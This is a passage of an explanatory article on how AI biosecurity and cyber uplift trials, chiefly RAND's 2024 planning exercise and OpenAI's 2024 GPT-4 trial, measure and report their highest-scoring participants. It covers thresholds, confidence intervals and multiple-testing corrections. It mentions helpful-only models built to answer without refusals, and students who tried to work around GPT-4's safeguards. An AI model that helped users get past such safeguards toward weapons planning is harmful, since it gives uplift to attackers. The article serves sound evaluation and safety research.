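# What AI biosecurity and cyber uplift trials showed about their best participants

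## What an uplift trial measures and how its best participants are reported

An uplift trial assigns people to do a task with or without an AI system and compares their results. Uplift is how much better the people with AI access do. The method comes from medicine, where researchers give a drug to randomly chosen patients and withhold it from others. Economists and psychologists adopted it long before anyone used it to study AI.

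AI developers and governments now use such trials to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all published safety frameworks that tie a model's release to risk thresholds, according to the Amazon-led paper *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A written test can show what a model knows, but measuring how much it helps people requires an experiment with them.

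Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call "uplift" a misnomer because some trials find that AI does not help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has also applied the word to differences between versions of a model, with no human participants. For attack risk, the comparison that matters is between people with AI and people without it.

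### The steps of a trial

Recruitment limits what a trial can find. Researchers can't recruit terrorists or criminal hackers, so they use students, professionals and specialists in the field as stand-ins. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most hands-on trials will use college students. Some trials deliberately cap participants' skill. For the biology part of their study, Gupta and colleagues accepted people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. The best participant in such a trial is therefore the best of a group of near-beginners. Across all four weapon domains in the study, more than 2,000 people registered and 527 took part.

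A random draw then decides who gets the AI. It is meant to spread talent, motivation and prior knowledge evenly between the groups, called arms, so that a later difference in scores comes from the AI and not from the people. The draw does this reliably only when the arms are large. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an eight-week laboratory trial, randomly split 153 novices into arms of 77 and 76. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before the draw. Training only the AI arm afterwards could teach those participants some of the subject along with the tool, a risk that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) raise in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard.

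The control arm has no AI access but usually keeps the ordinary internet, since an attacker already has that and the trial measures what AI adds to it. The AI arm gets both. Developers who want to know the most a model could help an attacker sometimes supply a helpful-only model, a version made to answer without its usual refusals.

Keeping AI out of the control arm has become harder now that search engines return AI-written answers. Hong and colleagues blocked LLMs on the participants' laptops and on the network, but 4 of the 76 control participants still admitted to occasional AI use. Such use raises the control arm's scores and makes uplift look smaller than it is.

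Participants are not allowed to carry out a real attack, so they write plans, answer questions, do harmless laboratory work or break into simulated networks instead. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on untested routes. Time and pay also matter because real attackers may be persistent. McCaslin and colleagues suggest bonuses for reaching milestones so that volunteers try comparably hard.

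Experts then grade the work without knowing which arm it came from, which keeps their opinions about AI out of the scores. Participants cannot be blinded because they know whether they are talking to a chatbot, and their expectations may change how hard they work. In Gupta and colleagues' study, at least four experts rated each plan, two on its technical side and two on its practical side, and another expert stepped in when two ratings were too far apart.

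The last step is to calculate the mean effect, which is the average score with AI minus the average score without it. Gupta and colleagues set their criteria for "material" uplift in advance. On at least one measure, the increase had to be statistically significant (too large to attribute to chance at the usual 5% level) and at least a tenth of the measure's full range. It also had to appear both when participants wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. Hong and colleagues' main analysis included the 25 people who quit or missed too many sessions and counted them as failures. Leaving them out could have undone the balance created by random assignment.

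### Why the average is not enough

An attack needs only one capable person or a small group. Paskov and colleagues make the broader point that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour, while a trial's headline result describes the typical participant. So people who worry about attacks also look at the upper tail, the highest-scoring participants in an arm.

The average is still relevant. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits the risk of cyber attacks into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Helping weak performers plausibly increases the number of attackers, while helping strong ones plausibly increases their chance of success and the damage they do. In its models, AI does not consistently help low-level or high-level attackers more, although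 the study's authors advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

An invented example shows how far the average and the upper tail can diverge. Five people work without AI. Two other groups of five, arm A and arm B, work with different AI systems. Everyone receives a score out of 100. The researchers set a danger line at 80 and treat any score at or above it as worrying.

| | Control arm | AI arm A | AI arm B |
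|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 10, 10, 20, 20, 60 | 40, 40, 50, 50, 60 | 20, 20, 20, 80, 100 |
| Average | 24 | 48 | 48 |
| Average with AI ÷ average without | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average of the four lowest | 15 | 45 | 35 |
| Highest score | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| People at or above 80 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both AI systems double the average score, so the averages alone don't distinguish them. In arm A, the four lowest scorers triple their scores, from 15 to 45, while the best score stays at 60. In arm B, the middle participant scores 20, the same as in the control arm, but two people cross the danger line.

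Real results can look like arm A. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on ordinary tasks unrelated to security, in which AI closed 75% of the gap between less and more educated participants. With AI, only about 13% of the less educated and 21% of the more educated reached the top band of scores.

### Four ways to report the best participants

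The simplest figure is the highest score in each arm. It shows the best result anyone achieved, but it rests on one person and tends to rise with the size of the arm, since a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. An equal maximum also does not prove that AI did nothing for the strongest participant. The people who scored 60 in arm A and in the control arm are different people, and the one in arm A might have scored 30 without AI. Testing the same people twice would help. Gupta and colleagues did this with one group, who planned without the model on one day and revised with it on another. Nobody in that study revised without the model, though, so the gain mixes the model's help with the benefit of a second try.

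Counting the participants who score above a danger line uses more of the data. OpenAI drew its line at 8 points out of 10 in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The result depends on where the line is. Moving it from 80 to 50 in the invented example changes the counts to one in the control arm, three in arm A and two in arm B, which makes A look like the more dangerous system. Researchers who choose a line after seeing the scores can get nearly any answer they want. The count also needs to be compared with a control count. Graders in the Amazon-led study judged that the model taught at an expert level in 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans and 69% of the chemistry plans, both well above a preset line of 10%. The study did not confirm material uplift in either field. The percentages described the model's teaching, and there was no control arm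 to compare them with.

Some trials separately analyse an expert subgroup, made up of the more skilled participants. This subgroup differs from the upper tail, since the two people who crossed the line in arm B could be experienced specialists or beginners who used the AI unusually well. Their scores alone don't show which, so researchers have to measure skill before the trial starts. They also need far more participants than they usually have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts the sample needed to test whether an effect differs between groups at about four times the sample needed to detect the effect itself. The median trial that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants, which leaves about 27 people in each cell when split into two arms and two skill levels.

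The uplift ratio is the average score with AI divided by the average score without it, and it is 2.0 for both arms in the table. For a pass-or-fail task, the average is the share of people who pass, and researchers call the ratio a risk ratio. A ratio lets readers compare tests marked on different scales, which is probably part of its appeal. But it doesn't show how individuals performed, and it can be larger when the control arm scores low. On a test marked out of 100, the ratio can reach about 4.2 if the control arm averages 24, but only about 1.7 if the control arm is made up of specialists who average 60. A small ratio among skilled people may therefore reflect their high starting scores. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that state actors and similarly equipped groups may show little relative uplift because they are already capable, yet a modest gain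 could matter more in absolute terms. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise.

### Chance, and tasks of the wrong difficulty

All four figures come with uncertainty, which researchers usually express as a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. If a trial were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true effect. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 77 people with AI and 5 of the 76 without it finished the core sequence of tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not show that AI had no effect.

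The mean effect is 24 points in both arm A and arm B, but a standard interval calculation gives a range of roughly −1 to 49 points for A and −24 to 72 for B. B's interval is wider because the two high scores that make the arm alarming also spread out its results. Testing only the average would therefore give weaker evidence for B than for A.

The same calculation shows why it would be a mistake to read too much into the two high scorers. If they were simply very able people who would have scored 80 and 100 in either arm, random assignment to two groups of five would still put both in the AI arm two times in nine.

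The difficulty of the task can also hide differences. A floor effect appears when a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails, and a ceiling effect when it is so easy that nearly everyone succeeds. Hong and colleagues saw a floor effect. About 94% of their participants did not finish the core sequence, and the low completion rates left the trial with little power to separate the arms. A ceiling effect hides differences among the best participants. If the invented test had stopped at 60 marks, the 80 and the 100 in arm B would both have become 60. Arm B's average would have dropped from 48 to 36 and its best score would have matched everyone else's, making it look like the safer of the two systems.

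RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran one of the early trials, reported in *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). OpenAI published its own trial the same year. Anthropic has since run planning trials, Active Site ran the laboratory trial reported by Hong and colleagues, and other teams have tested expert biologists and people with cyber skills.

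## Highest scores in RAND's 2024 planning exercise

The highest-scoring plan in RAND's exercise came from a team that had AI, but plans written with AI scored slightly lower on average than plans written without it. Both results, which Mouton and colleagues published in January 2024, are based on very few teams.

### How the exercise worked

The participants were 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. They worked in teams of three and played non-state attackers planning a biological attack. Four fictional scenarios set out the attackers' aims, target and resources. RAND gave each scenario to three regular teams, 12 in all, and randomly assigned the tools each could use. One team per scenario had only the internet. The other two also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023, which RAND called LLM A and LLM B. Both models kept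 their usual safeguards, so the results don't extend to helpful-only models.

Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models.

Three more teams, all with AI, worked on scenario 3. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The third knew language models very well but had no background in biology or operations. RAND added this third team (the "black cell" in its report) partway through, after seeing regular teams struggle to get useful help from the models. Mouton and colleagues describe all 15 teams as randomly assigned, but RAND created the black cell to find out whether skill with models would help, so it could hardly have been assigned to the internet-only group.

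Eight adjudicators, four in biology and four in security, scored the written plans from 1 to 9. RAND called scores of 1 to 3 untenable, 4 to 6 problematic and 7 to 9 satisfactory. The adjudicators first scored the plans alone and then met for two days. For each plan, the adjudicator who had given the lowest score explained their score, followed by the one who had given the highest, and after discussion everyone gave a final score. Half of the adjudicators worked for RAND or Gryphon Scientific, the two organisations that supplied the participants.

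RAND calculated each plan's overall score, called viability, as the square root of the product of its biology and operations scores. This penalises lopsided plans, because RAND reasoned that an attack needs both parts to work. Scores of 3 and 3 give a viability of 3.0, while 5 and 1 give 2.2.

### The scores

| Scenario and team | Internet only | Internet + LLM A | Internet + LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
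| 1, regular teams | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2, regular teams | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3, regular teams | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4, regular teams | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| **Average of regular teams** | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |
| 3, added teams with little biology or AI experience | – | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| 3, added AI-skilled team | – | – | 5.24 |

The eight regular teams with AI averaged 3.30, 0.22 points lower than the 3.52 averaged by the four without it (p = 0.64). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 64% of the time, so the result is far from significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval implied by RAND's scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better.

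Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points below them (p = 0.25). From the chat logs and interviews, RAND concluded that LLM A refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more readily, but its users lost time checking its answers. One team had the lowest score of the regular 12 even though it had told the researchers that it was getting the information it needed from LLM B.

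The control arm had only four teams, so a single team could shift its average substantially. In scenario 4, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and both AI teams beat it. Without scenario 4, the AI teams would have trailed by nearly 0.6 points instead of 0.22. Mouton and colleagues estimated that their sample could detect an effect of about one point, and that detecting 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. Under the usual rule that halving the effect quadruples the sample needed, it would take closer to twenty times as many.

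### The plan that scored 5.24

The AI-skilled team scored highest, but its score isn't directly comparable with the others. The team started and finished later than everyone else. Only four adjudicators scored its plan, two in biology and two in operations, and the plan did not go through formal adjudication, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.50 on average.

Subtracting 0.50 from the plan's score, or from its biology and operations scores separately, gives 4.74. That puts it below the 5.11 that a regular team with LLM A earned in scenario 2, so a team with AI still ranks first. The correction is rough because nobody knows how much discussion would have changed this plan's score. The plan would have had to lose more than 0.92 from its original score to fall below the best internet-only plan, which scored 4.32.

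The scenarios also differed in difficulty. The adjudicators considered scenario 2 the easiest on the biology side, and the scores of 5.11 and 4.32 both came from it. The AI-skilled team worked on scenario 3, one of the harder ones. Its result is still impressive because it finished 1.67 points ahead of the internet-only team in that scenario, or 1.17 after the correction.

After reading the chat logs and talking to the team's members, Mouton and colleagues attributed its high biology score to diligent work with the academic literature. They also found that the team had not relied on the model for the central parts of its operational plan. The chat logs are decent evidence here because they record what the model supplied. But they can't show what the same three people would have written without the model, and RAND had no internet-only team of similar people for comparison.

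The AI-skilled team tied for the second-highest biology score of the 15 and had the highest operations score, without a background in either field. The upper tail of this exercise was therefore not an expert subgroup, at least not in the sense of people who already knew the subject. (The highest biology score, 5.75, went to an internet-only team.)

Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's composition seemed to explain more of the variation in scores than its access to AI. The clearest support comes from scenario 3, where three teams worked on the same problem with the same model and scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24, a spread of four points compared with a gap of 0.22 between the arms. The weakest team's biology and operations scores imply a viability of 1.94 rather than the reported 1.25, but it ranks last of the 15 either way.

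RAND picked two of those three teams for their unusual backgrounds, so the scores vary more than they would among ordinary teams. More importantly, the finding concerns variation across all the teams, so it doesn't show that AI gave able teams nothing. A strong team might gain more or less from a model than a weak one, and RAND's design can't show which because every team with an unusual background had AI. Mouton and colleagues similarly note that the two inexperienced teams might have done even worse without AI.

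### How often luck puts an AI team first

A first place for an AI team is weak evidence that AI helps the strongest performers, because 11 of the 15 teams had AI. If AI made no difference, and every team was equally likely to write the best plan, an AI team would come first 73% of the time. Among the 12 regular teams, eight had AI, so the figure is 67%.

The 67% figure is more reliable because every scenario had one regular team without AI and two with it, so that figure holds whichever scenario was easiest. The added teams were all in scenario 3, where five of the six teams had AI, so the 73% figure holds only if scenario 3 was no easier or harder than the others.

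The size of the lead adds no evidence either. The best regular AI plan scored 5.11, which was 0.79 points above the best internet-only plan. But that internet-only plan ranked second of the 12, so any split that put the 5.11 plan in the AI arm would have given that arm a lead of at least 0.79. Randomly shuffling the 12 scores between the arms produces a lead at least that large 67% of the time. With all 15 teams and the uncorrected 5.24, the AI arm took the top two places, which would happen by chance 52% of the time.

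Comparing arms of equal size would remove the larger AI arm's head start. Picking one of the two regular AI teams from each scenario at random leaves four AI teams to compare with the four internet-only teams. The best AI plan then beats the best internet-only plan exactly half the time, when the AI team that scored 5.11 is picked. Splitting the regular AI teams by model also gives arms of four. The best plan scored 5.11 with LLM A, 4.32 with the internet only and 3.37 with LLM B.

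The regular AI teams, the larger arm, wrote the best of the 12 plans and also the three worst. By chance alone, they would take all three bottom places about a quarter of the time.

An AI team's first place in RAND's exercise is weak evidence that AI helped. It would have been certain if teams with AI always won and 73% likely if AI were useless, so it favours the useful AI by a factor of only 1.4. First place would be surprising at the usual 5% level only if AI teams made up no more than one in 20 of the total, and nobody would design a trial that way.

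Developers still report maximum scores from small trials. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning trial in which 10 novices used a pre-launch version of the Beam model and 10 used a rival model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Beam group had the lower maximum, but with only three of the 20 participants scoring above zero, the top score would fall in the Kimi group half the time by chance. Beam's developers warned about the small sample and a significant outlier, and concluded only that neither model gave novices material help.

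### Comparing arms and clearing a bar

The Beam developers based their conclusion on whether anyone had scored high enough to worry about, rather than on which arm did better. RAND's highest score can help answer either question, but it is much more useful for the first.

To compare arms by their highest scores, researchers need a control arm, arms of similar size and enough participants to rule out luck. RAND had a control arm but met neither of the other conditions, so the 5.24 score can't show whether AI raised the upper tail.

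RAND's satisfactory band, which began at 7, was an absolute bar, meaning a fixed standard like the danger line described earlier. No plan reached it. The best plan fell 1.76 points short, and even the best biology score was 1.25 short. The unequal arm sizes matter less for this result, because a larger group has more chances to clear the bar, which makes its failure to do so more informative.

None of the 11 AI teams wrote a satisfactory plan, but that doesn't rule out an alarming success rate among similar teams. If the 11 were a random sample of such teams, their results would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a success rate of up to 24%, because at that rate all 11 would still fail about 5% of the time.

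The reassuring result also depends on where RAND set the bar for "satisfactory". A 5 meant a plan with several modest flaws that needed some attention, and a 6 meant one with only minor flaws that needed minimal adjustment, yet RAND classed both scores as problematic. If a more cautious reader drew the line at 5, two AI plans and no internet-only plans would reach it, or one AI plan after the 0.50 correction. A line drawn after seeing the scores proves little, except that the result is sensitive to the choice of threshold.

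The adjudicators judged only planning, and Mouton and colleagues expected that carrying out a plan would be harder than writing one. A plan below the threshold has failed at an early stage, and Anthropic has similarly remarked that the best plan in one of its own trials would still have failed. If a plan met the threshold, that would be a warning, but it wouldn't prove that its writers could carry it out. The writers in this exercise were professional researchers with no intention of carrying out an attack.

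Clearing the bar would not show that AI was responsible, either. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the model's teaching passed the preset bar in all four weapon domains, but the comparison with people using public tools confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain.

### How commentators read the result

RAND's publicity was more confident than its researchers. Its newsletter item *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (25 January 2024) said the results suggested that the models of the time did not increase the operational risk of an attack by a non-state actor. In the full study, Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

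Reviewers mostly reported the average. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) wrote that teams with AI did not score significantly higher, and left out the top score of 5.24. That omission is reasonable, since the top score isn't evidence of uplift. They also described the study as exploratory. But they concluded overall that access to current models does not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack, and a trial that could only detect effects of at least about one point can't give that conclusion much support.

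Matthew Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the best team, which was skilled in AI, scored almost twice as high as the corresponding regular teams. This is right if those are the two regular AI teams in scenario 3, which averaged 2.81. The best team scored about 1.5 times as high as the internet-only team in the same scenario, or 1.3 times after subtracting 0.50. The internet-only comparison is the relevant one for uplift, although the teams' different backgrounds undermine it.

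Walsh also wrote that the team was good at interpreting academic literature about language models, but Mouton and colleagues were referring to biology research. The error makes the high score look like a result of AI skill, whereas RAND attributed it to the team's careful reading of the biology. Walsh still reached the same conclusion as RAND, that who is on a team probably matters more than whether it has a language model.

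He also argued, fairly, that RAND had tested planning but drawn a conclusion about the risk of attacks. He added that the same difference in scores might have been significant with many more participants. This is true, but in RAND's study the teams with AI scored lower on average. A larger trial with the same averages would have shown that the models made plans worse on average, but not whether they made a rare team's plan much better.

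The models tested in the exercise are now three years old. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, argue that three models from 2024 could already guide motivated users through difficult biological work. They tested what the models could explain by questioning them directly, without a control arm, so they did not measure how much people gained from the explanations. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants planning with Claude 4 models scored much higher than participants with only the internet.

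## Expert subgroups and high-score counts in OpenAI's 2024 trial

In RAND's exercise, teams with AI scored slightly lower on average than teams without it. In OpenAI's trial, published on 31 January 2024, people with GPT-4 scored higher than people with only the internet, and biologists with PhDs gained more than students. More experts with GPT-4 than without it also reached a score that OpenAI considered worrying. None of these differences was statistically significant by the company's main test, and critics soon disputed its choice of test.

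### How the trial worked

The 100 participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each cohort to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 to use the internet alone. The study therefore had both a control group and randomisation, although Gupta and colleagues list it among studies with neither.

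Each participant worked alone in a supervised session of up to five hours. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each of five stages in the creation of a biological threat. Each task involved a different agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan. Participants took the tasks in random order. The time limit probably mattered little, because only two people failed to finish, and the median expert and the median student each took just over three hours.

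An expert from Gryphon with a PhD in virology marked the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. A second expert confirmed the marks, and an automated grader also checked them. The marks covered accuracy (whether an answer included every key step), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry out those steps) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

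On the accuracy scale, anyone who missed an early step got no credit for more advanced steps in that part of the answer, because in practice the early mistake would make the later steps fail. Walsh pointed out that a person who made one early error and got everything else right would score about the same as a person who knew nothing. Under this rule, a chatbot could raise someone's score by several points just by supplying one missing early step.

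### The average gains

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| People with GPT-4 / without | 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 |
| Version of GPT-4 | Helpful-only | Standard |
| Mean gain in accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Mean gain in completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Innovation scores were low in every group. GPT-4 did not make participants faster, and they did not find the tasks any easier with it.

The accuracy gain is more informative than the completeness gain. Language models tend to write long, detailed answers, while people using the internet don't always write down every detail they find. OpenAI therefore suspected that some of the completeness gain came from people writing more rather than learning more.

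These gains measure the effect of access to GPT-4, whether or not people used it. A small but significant fraction of the AI arm ignored the model, while others relied on it entirely. The participants' version also had no web browsing or data analysis tools. For both reasons, the trial may understate what GPT-4 could do for someone determined to get the most out of it.

The experts' gain of 0.88 is just below the minimum that Gupta and colleagues later set for "material" uplift, which would be 0.9 on a scale from 1 to 10.

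OpenAI ran a separate test for each measure, task and cohort and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. But it acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

### The experts had a different model

The experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students, but they also had a better tool, so the gap doesn't by itself show that GPT-4 helps people more when they already know biology. OpenAI gave the experts a helpful-only research version of GPT-4 and the students the standard model. For security reasons, it reserved the helpful-only version for the vetted experts, who worked under in-person monitoring at a secure site.

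OpenAI noticed that students with the model spent a non-trivial amount of time trying to work around its safeguards. A keyword search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The difference was smaller when GPT-4 itself classified the responses, with 28 in the student group and 17 in the expert group containing a refusal or a technical error.

Each gain is still a fair estimate for its own cohort, because access to the AI was randomly assigned within that cohort. The 0.88 estimates the helpful-only model's effect on these experts, and the 0.25 estimates the standard model's effect on these students. The comparison between the cohorts was not randomized, so the extra 0.63 points could come from expertise, the model, or both.

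*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends that small trials look for the mechanisms behind uplift rather than focus on statistical significance. OpenAI briefly tried this by reading ten responses from each cohort's AI arm. The experts asked more detailed questions, which fits the idea that knowledge helps people use a chatbot. But the helpful-only model also differed from the standard model in ways unrelated to refusals. In one example, it listed 18 items and the standard model listed 10. The responses therefore support both expertise and model differences as explanations.

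About half of the students used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. OpenAI found no effect of prior use on accuracy, although the groups were too small to be sure. The students, whose median age was 25, were also more educated and experienced than the company had intended. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts.

The obvious remedy is to let both cohorts use both versions. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) describes a follow-up that randomly assigned experts and novices to the internet, GPT-4o or a helpful-only GPT-4o, so researchers can compare experts and novices who used the same version. The company reported pass rates in a chart and rated the model's biological risk as low. Later trials that recruited only PhD biologists avoid the comparison, but trials that compare experts with novices on cyber tasks have the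 same problem.

### Testing the gap between two gains

The trial would have been too small to show that experts gained more than students even if both cohorts had used the same model. Testing this requires the standard error of the difference between the two groups' gains, which is how much that difference would typically vary by chance.

Suppose people's average accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the average of 25 people is 1.5 ÷ √25 = 0.3. A gain is the difference between two such averages, so its standard error is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. The gap between two gains involves four averages, so its standard error is √(4 × 0.3²) = 0.6.

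The gap of 0.63 is therefore about one standard error. If experts and students really gained the same amount, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 30% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from experts gaining 0.6 points less than students to 1.8 points more.

The standard deviation of 1.5 is an assumption, and the raw scores that OpenAI released with its report would give the exact value. OpenAI's footnote allows a rough check. For a gain of 0.88 to pass a one-sided 5% test with 25 experts per arm, the standard deviation must be below about 1.9. If the footnote refers to both cohorts combined, the limit is about 1.7. A value near either limit would make the gap of 0.63 even harder to distinguish from chance. That gap would be significant only if the standard deviation were below about 0.8, which seems unlikely on a ten-point scale with such harsh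 marking.

This result is consistent with the separate gains for experts and students. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the experts' gain is 2.1 standard errors from zero and passes an uncorrected test, while the students' gain is 0.6 standard errors from zero and doesn't. But the students' interval is wide enough to include a gain as large as the experts', so these tests don't show that GPT-4 helped experts and not students.

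A trial would need about 180 people in each of the four groups, or more than 700 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.63 at the usual 5% significance level. That is seven times the size of OpenAI's trial. Even a trial that large could not separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the model version if the two cohorts used different versions.

### Counting the people above the line

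OpenAI also counted high scorers. In principle, only an accuracy score of 10 meant that someone had completed a step. OpenAI reasoned that scores near 10 were also worrying, so it set its threshold for concern at 8. It repeated the analysis with thresholds of 7, 9 and 10.

For each task, OpenAI used Barnard's exact test to compare the number of people at or above the line in the two arms. The test calculates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if AI had no effect and everyone had the same chance of reaching the line. That shared chance is unknown, so the test calculates the probability for every possible value and reports the highest. It is called "exact" because it calculates probabilities directly from the possible counts instead of using an approximation that works poorly in small samples.

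Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a critic of the study, read the expert counts for the formulation task from OpenAI's table. One of the 25 experts without GPT-4 reached a score of 8, compared with four of the 25 with it. A one-sided Barnard's test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level.

A simpler calculation gives a similar result. If the same five experts would have reached the threshold with or without GPT-4, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the AI arm 17% of the time.

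OpenAI also counted the high scores across the five tasks and compared the totals. Its appendix reports similar results for cutoffs of 7 and 8. More experts reached the cutoff with GPT-4, but the increase was not significant for any single task or for the total, though OpenAI described the effect on the total as moderately large. Cutoffs of 9 and 10 were uninformative because very few people scored that high on any task except ideation. The choice of cutoff created this floor effect, and the same answers could look worrying at a cutoff of 8.

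The trial could reliably detect only very large changes in these counts. Suppose 10% of people without AI would reach the high-score threshold, or two or three out of 25. With 25 people per arm, a standard two-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raises that share to roughly 45%, or about 11 people. A one-sided test lowers the figure to about 40%, and correcting for five tasks raises it to about 55%. If GPT-4 truly raised the share from 4% to 16%, as in the formulation counts, a trial of this size would miss the effect more than two times in three. Detecting it reliably would take about 100 experts per arm.

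Counting high scores also discards information, because it treats a 7 the same as a 1. Suppose that AI raises everyone's score by 0.88 points, that the standard deviation is 1.5 and that the scores follow a bell curve. If 10% of the control arm is above the high-score threshold, about 24% of the AI arm will be. With 25 people per arm and a one-sided 5% test, comparing averages would detect the change about two-thirds of the time, and comparing counts only about one-third. Comparing counts works better when AI greatly raises a few people's scores and does little for everyone else's. That may be the more dangerous pattern, but nobody can assume it in advance.

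### The argument over the correction

OpenAI compared the arms on five measures, for five tasks and in two cohorts, which makes 50 tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 50 tests a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.001.

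Marcus objected in February 2024 that the correction was the wrong tool. He argued that it suits researchers who search through many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas this study had one obvious question, which was whether a language model makes people more accurate. He recommended a single test of overall accuracy, which would be significant according to the company's own footnote. He thought the error was probably inadvertent, but that it had led the company to understate the danger.

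He is largely right about the overall question. The correction makes sense for deciding which of the 50 individual results to believe, but it is a poor way to decide whether GPT-4 helped at all. Small gains across five tasks can together be convincing evidence even if none is convincing alone, and testing each task separately ignores that combined evidence.

With a standard deviation of 1.5, the experts' accuracy gain has a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. Whether this is significant depends on how many tests are counted. It passes the 0.05 limit if expert accuracy is the only test, and barely passes the 0.025 limit that corrects for testing two cohorts. It fails if completeness is also counted, since four tests lower the limit to 0.0125. Naming one main test before the trial would have settled which limit applies. The result is best read as moderate evidence that helpful-only GPT-4 improved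 these experts' answers.

Marcus also made two weaker arguments. In one, he noted that more experts reached the high-score threshold with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks, and compared this to getting five tails in five coin flips, which happens one time in 32. But the five results are not independent like coin flips, because the same 50 experts did every task. If random assignment put abler people in the AI arm, that arm would tend to lead on every task. With a correlation of 0.5 between people's results on any two tasks, the AI arm would lead on all five about one time in six even if the model didn't help.

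Marcus also wrote that, on one reading, experts with GPT-4 were four times more likely to succeed at formulation. The ratio compares four high scorers with GPT-4 to one without it, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 33. One more high scorer in the control arm would have halved the ratio. A score of 8 also fell short of what OpenAI considered success. Marcus called the threshold arbitrary, said that thresholds waste information, and asked only for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test (one the researchers commit to publicly before collecting data). That request is sensible whichever side is right about the correction.

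Summaries of the trial tend to omit these distinctions. Walsh wrote that the results would have been significant without the correction, but OpenAI claimed this only for total accuracy, in a footnote. Peppin and colleagues reported "no statistically significant uplift" from GPT-4 and did not mention that experts and students had used different versions. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave a single uplift ratio of 1.15 for the whole trial and marked it as not significant.

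### Missed dangers and false alarms

In its own report, OpenAI had already questioned the usual standard of statistical significance. It argued that modern statistical methods are mostly designed to prevent false positives, which in a risk test are false alarms. A false negative may be far worse, because the test has then failed to give the early warning it was meant for.

The figures in the table are for 25 experts per arm and assume a standard deviation of 1.5 and a one-sided test of total accuracy.

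| Significance level | False alarms if AI has no effect | Misses if AI truly adds 0.88 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (corrected for 50 tests) | 0.1% | 87% |
| 5% | 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 20% | 11% |

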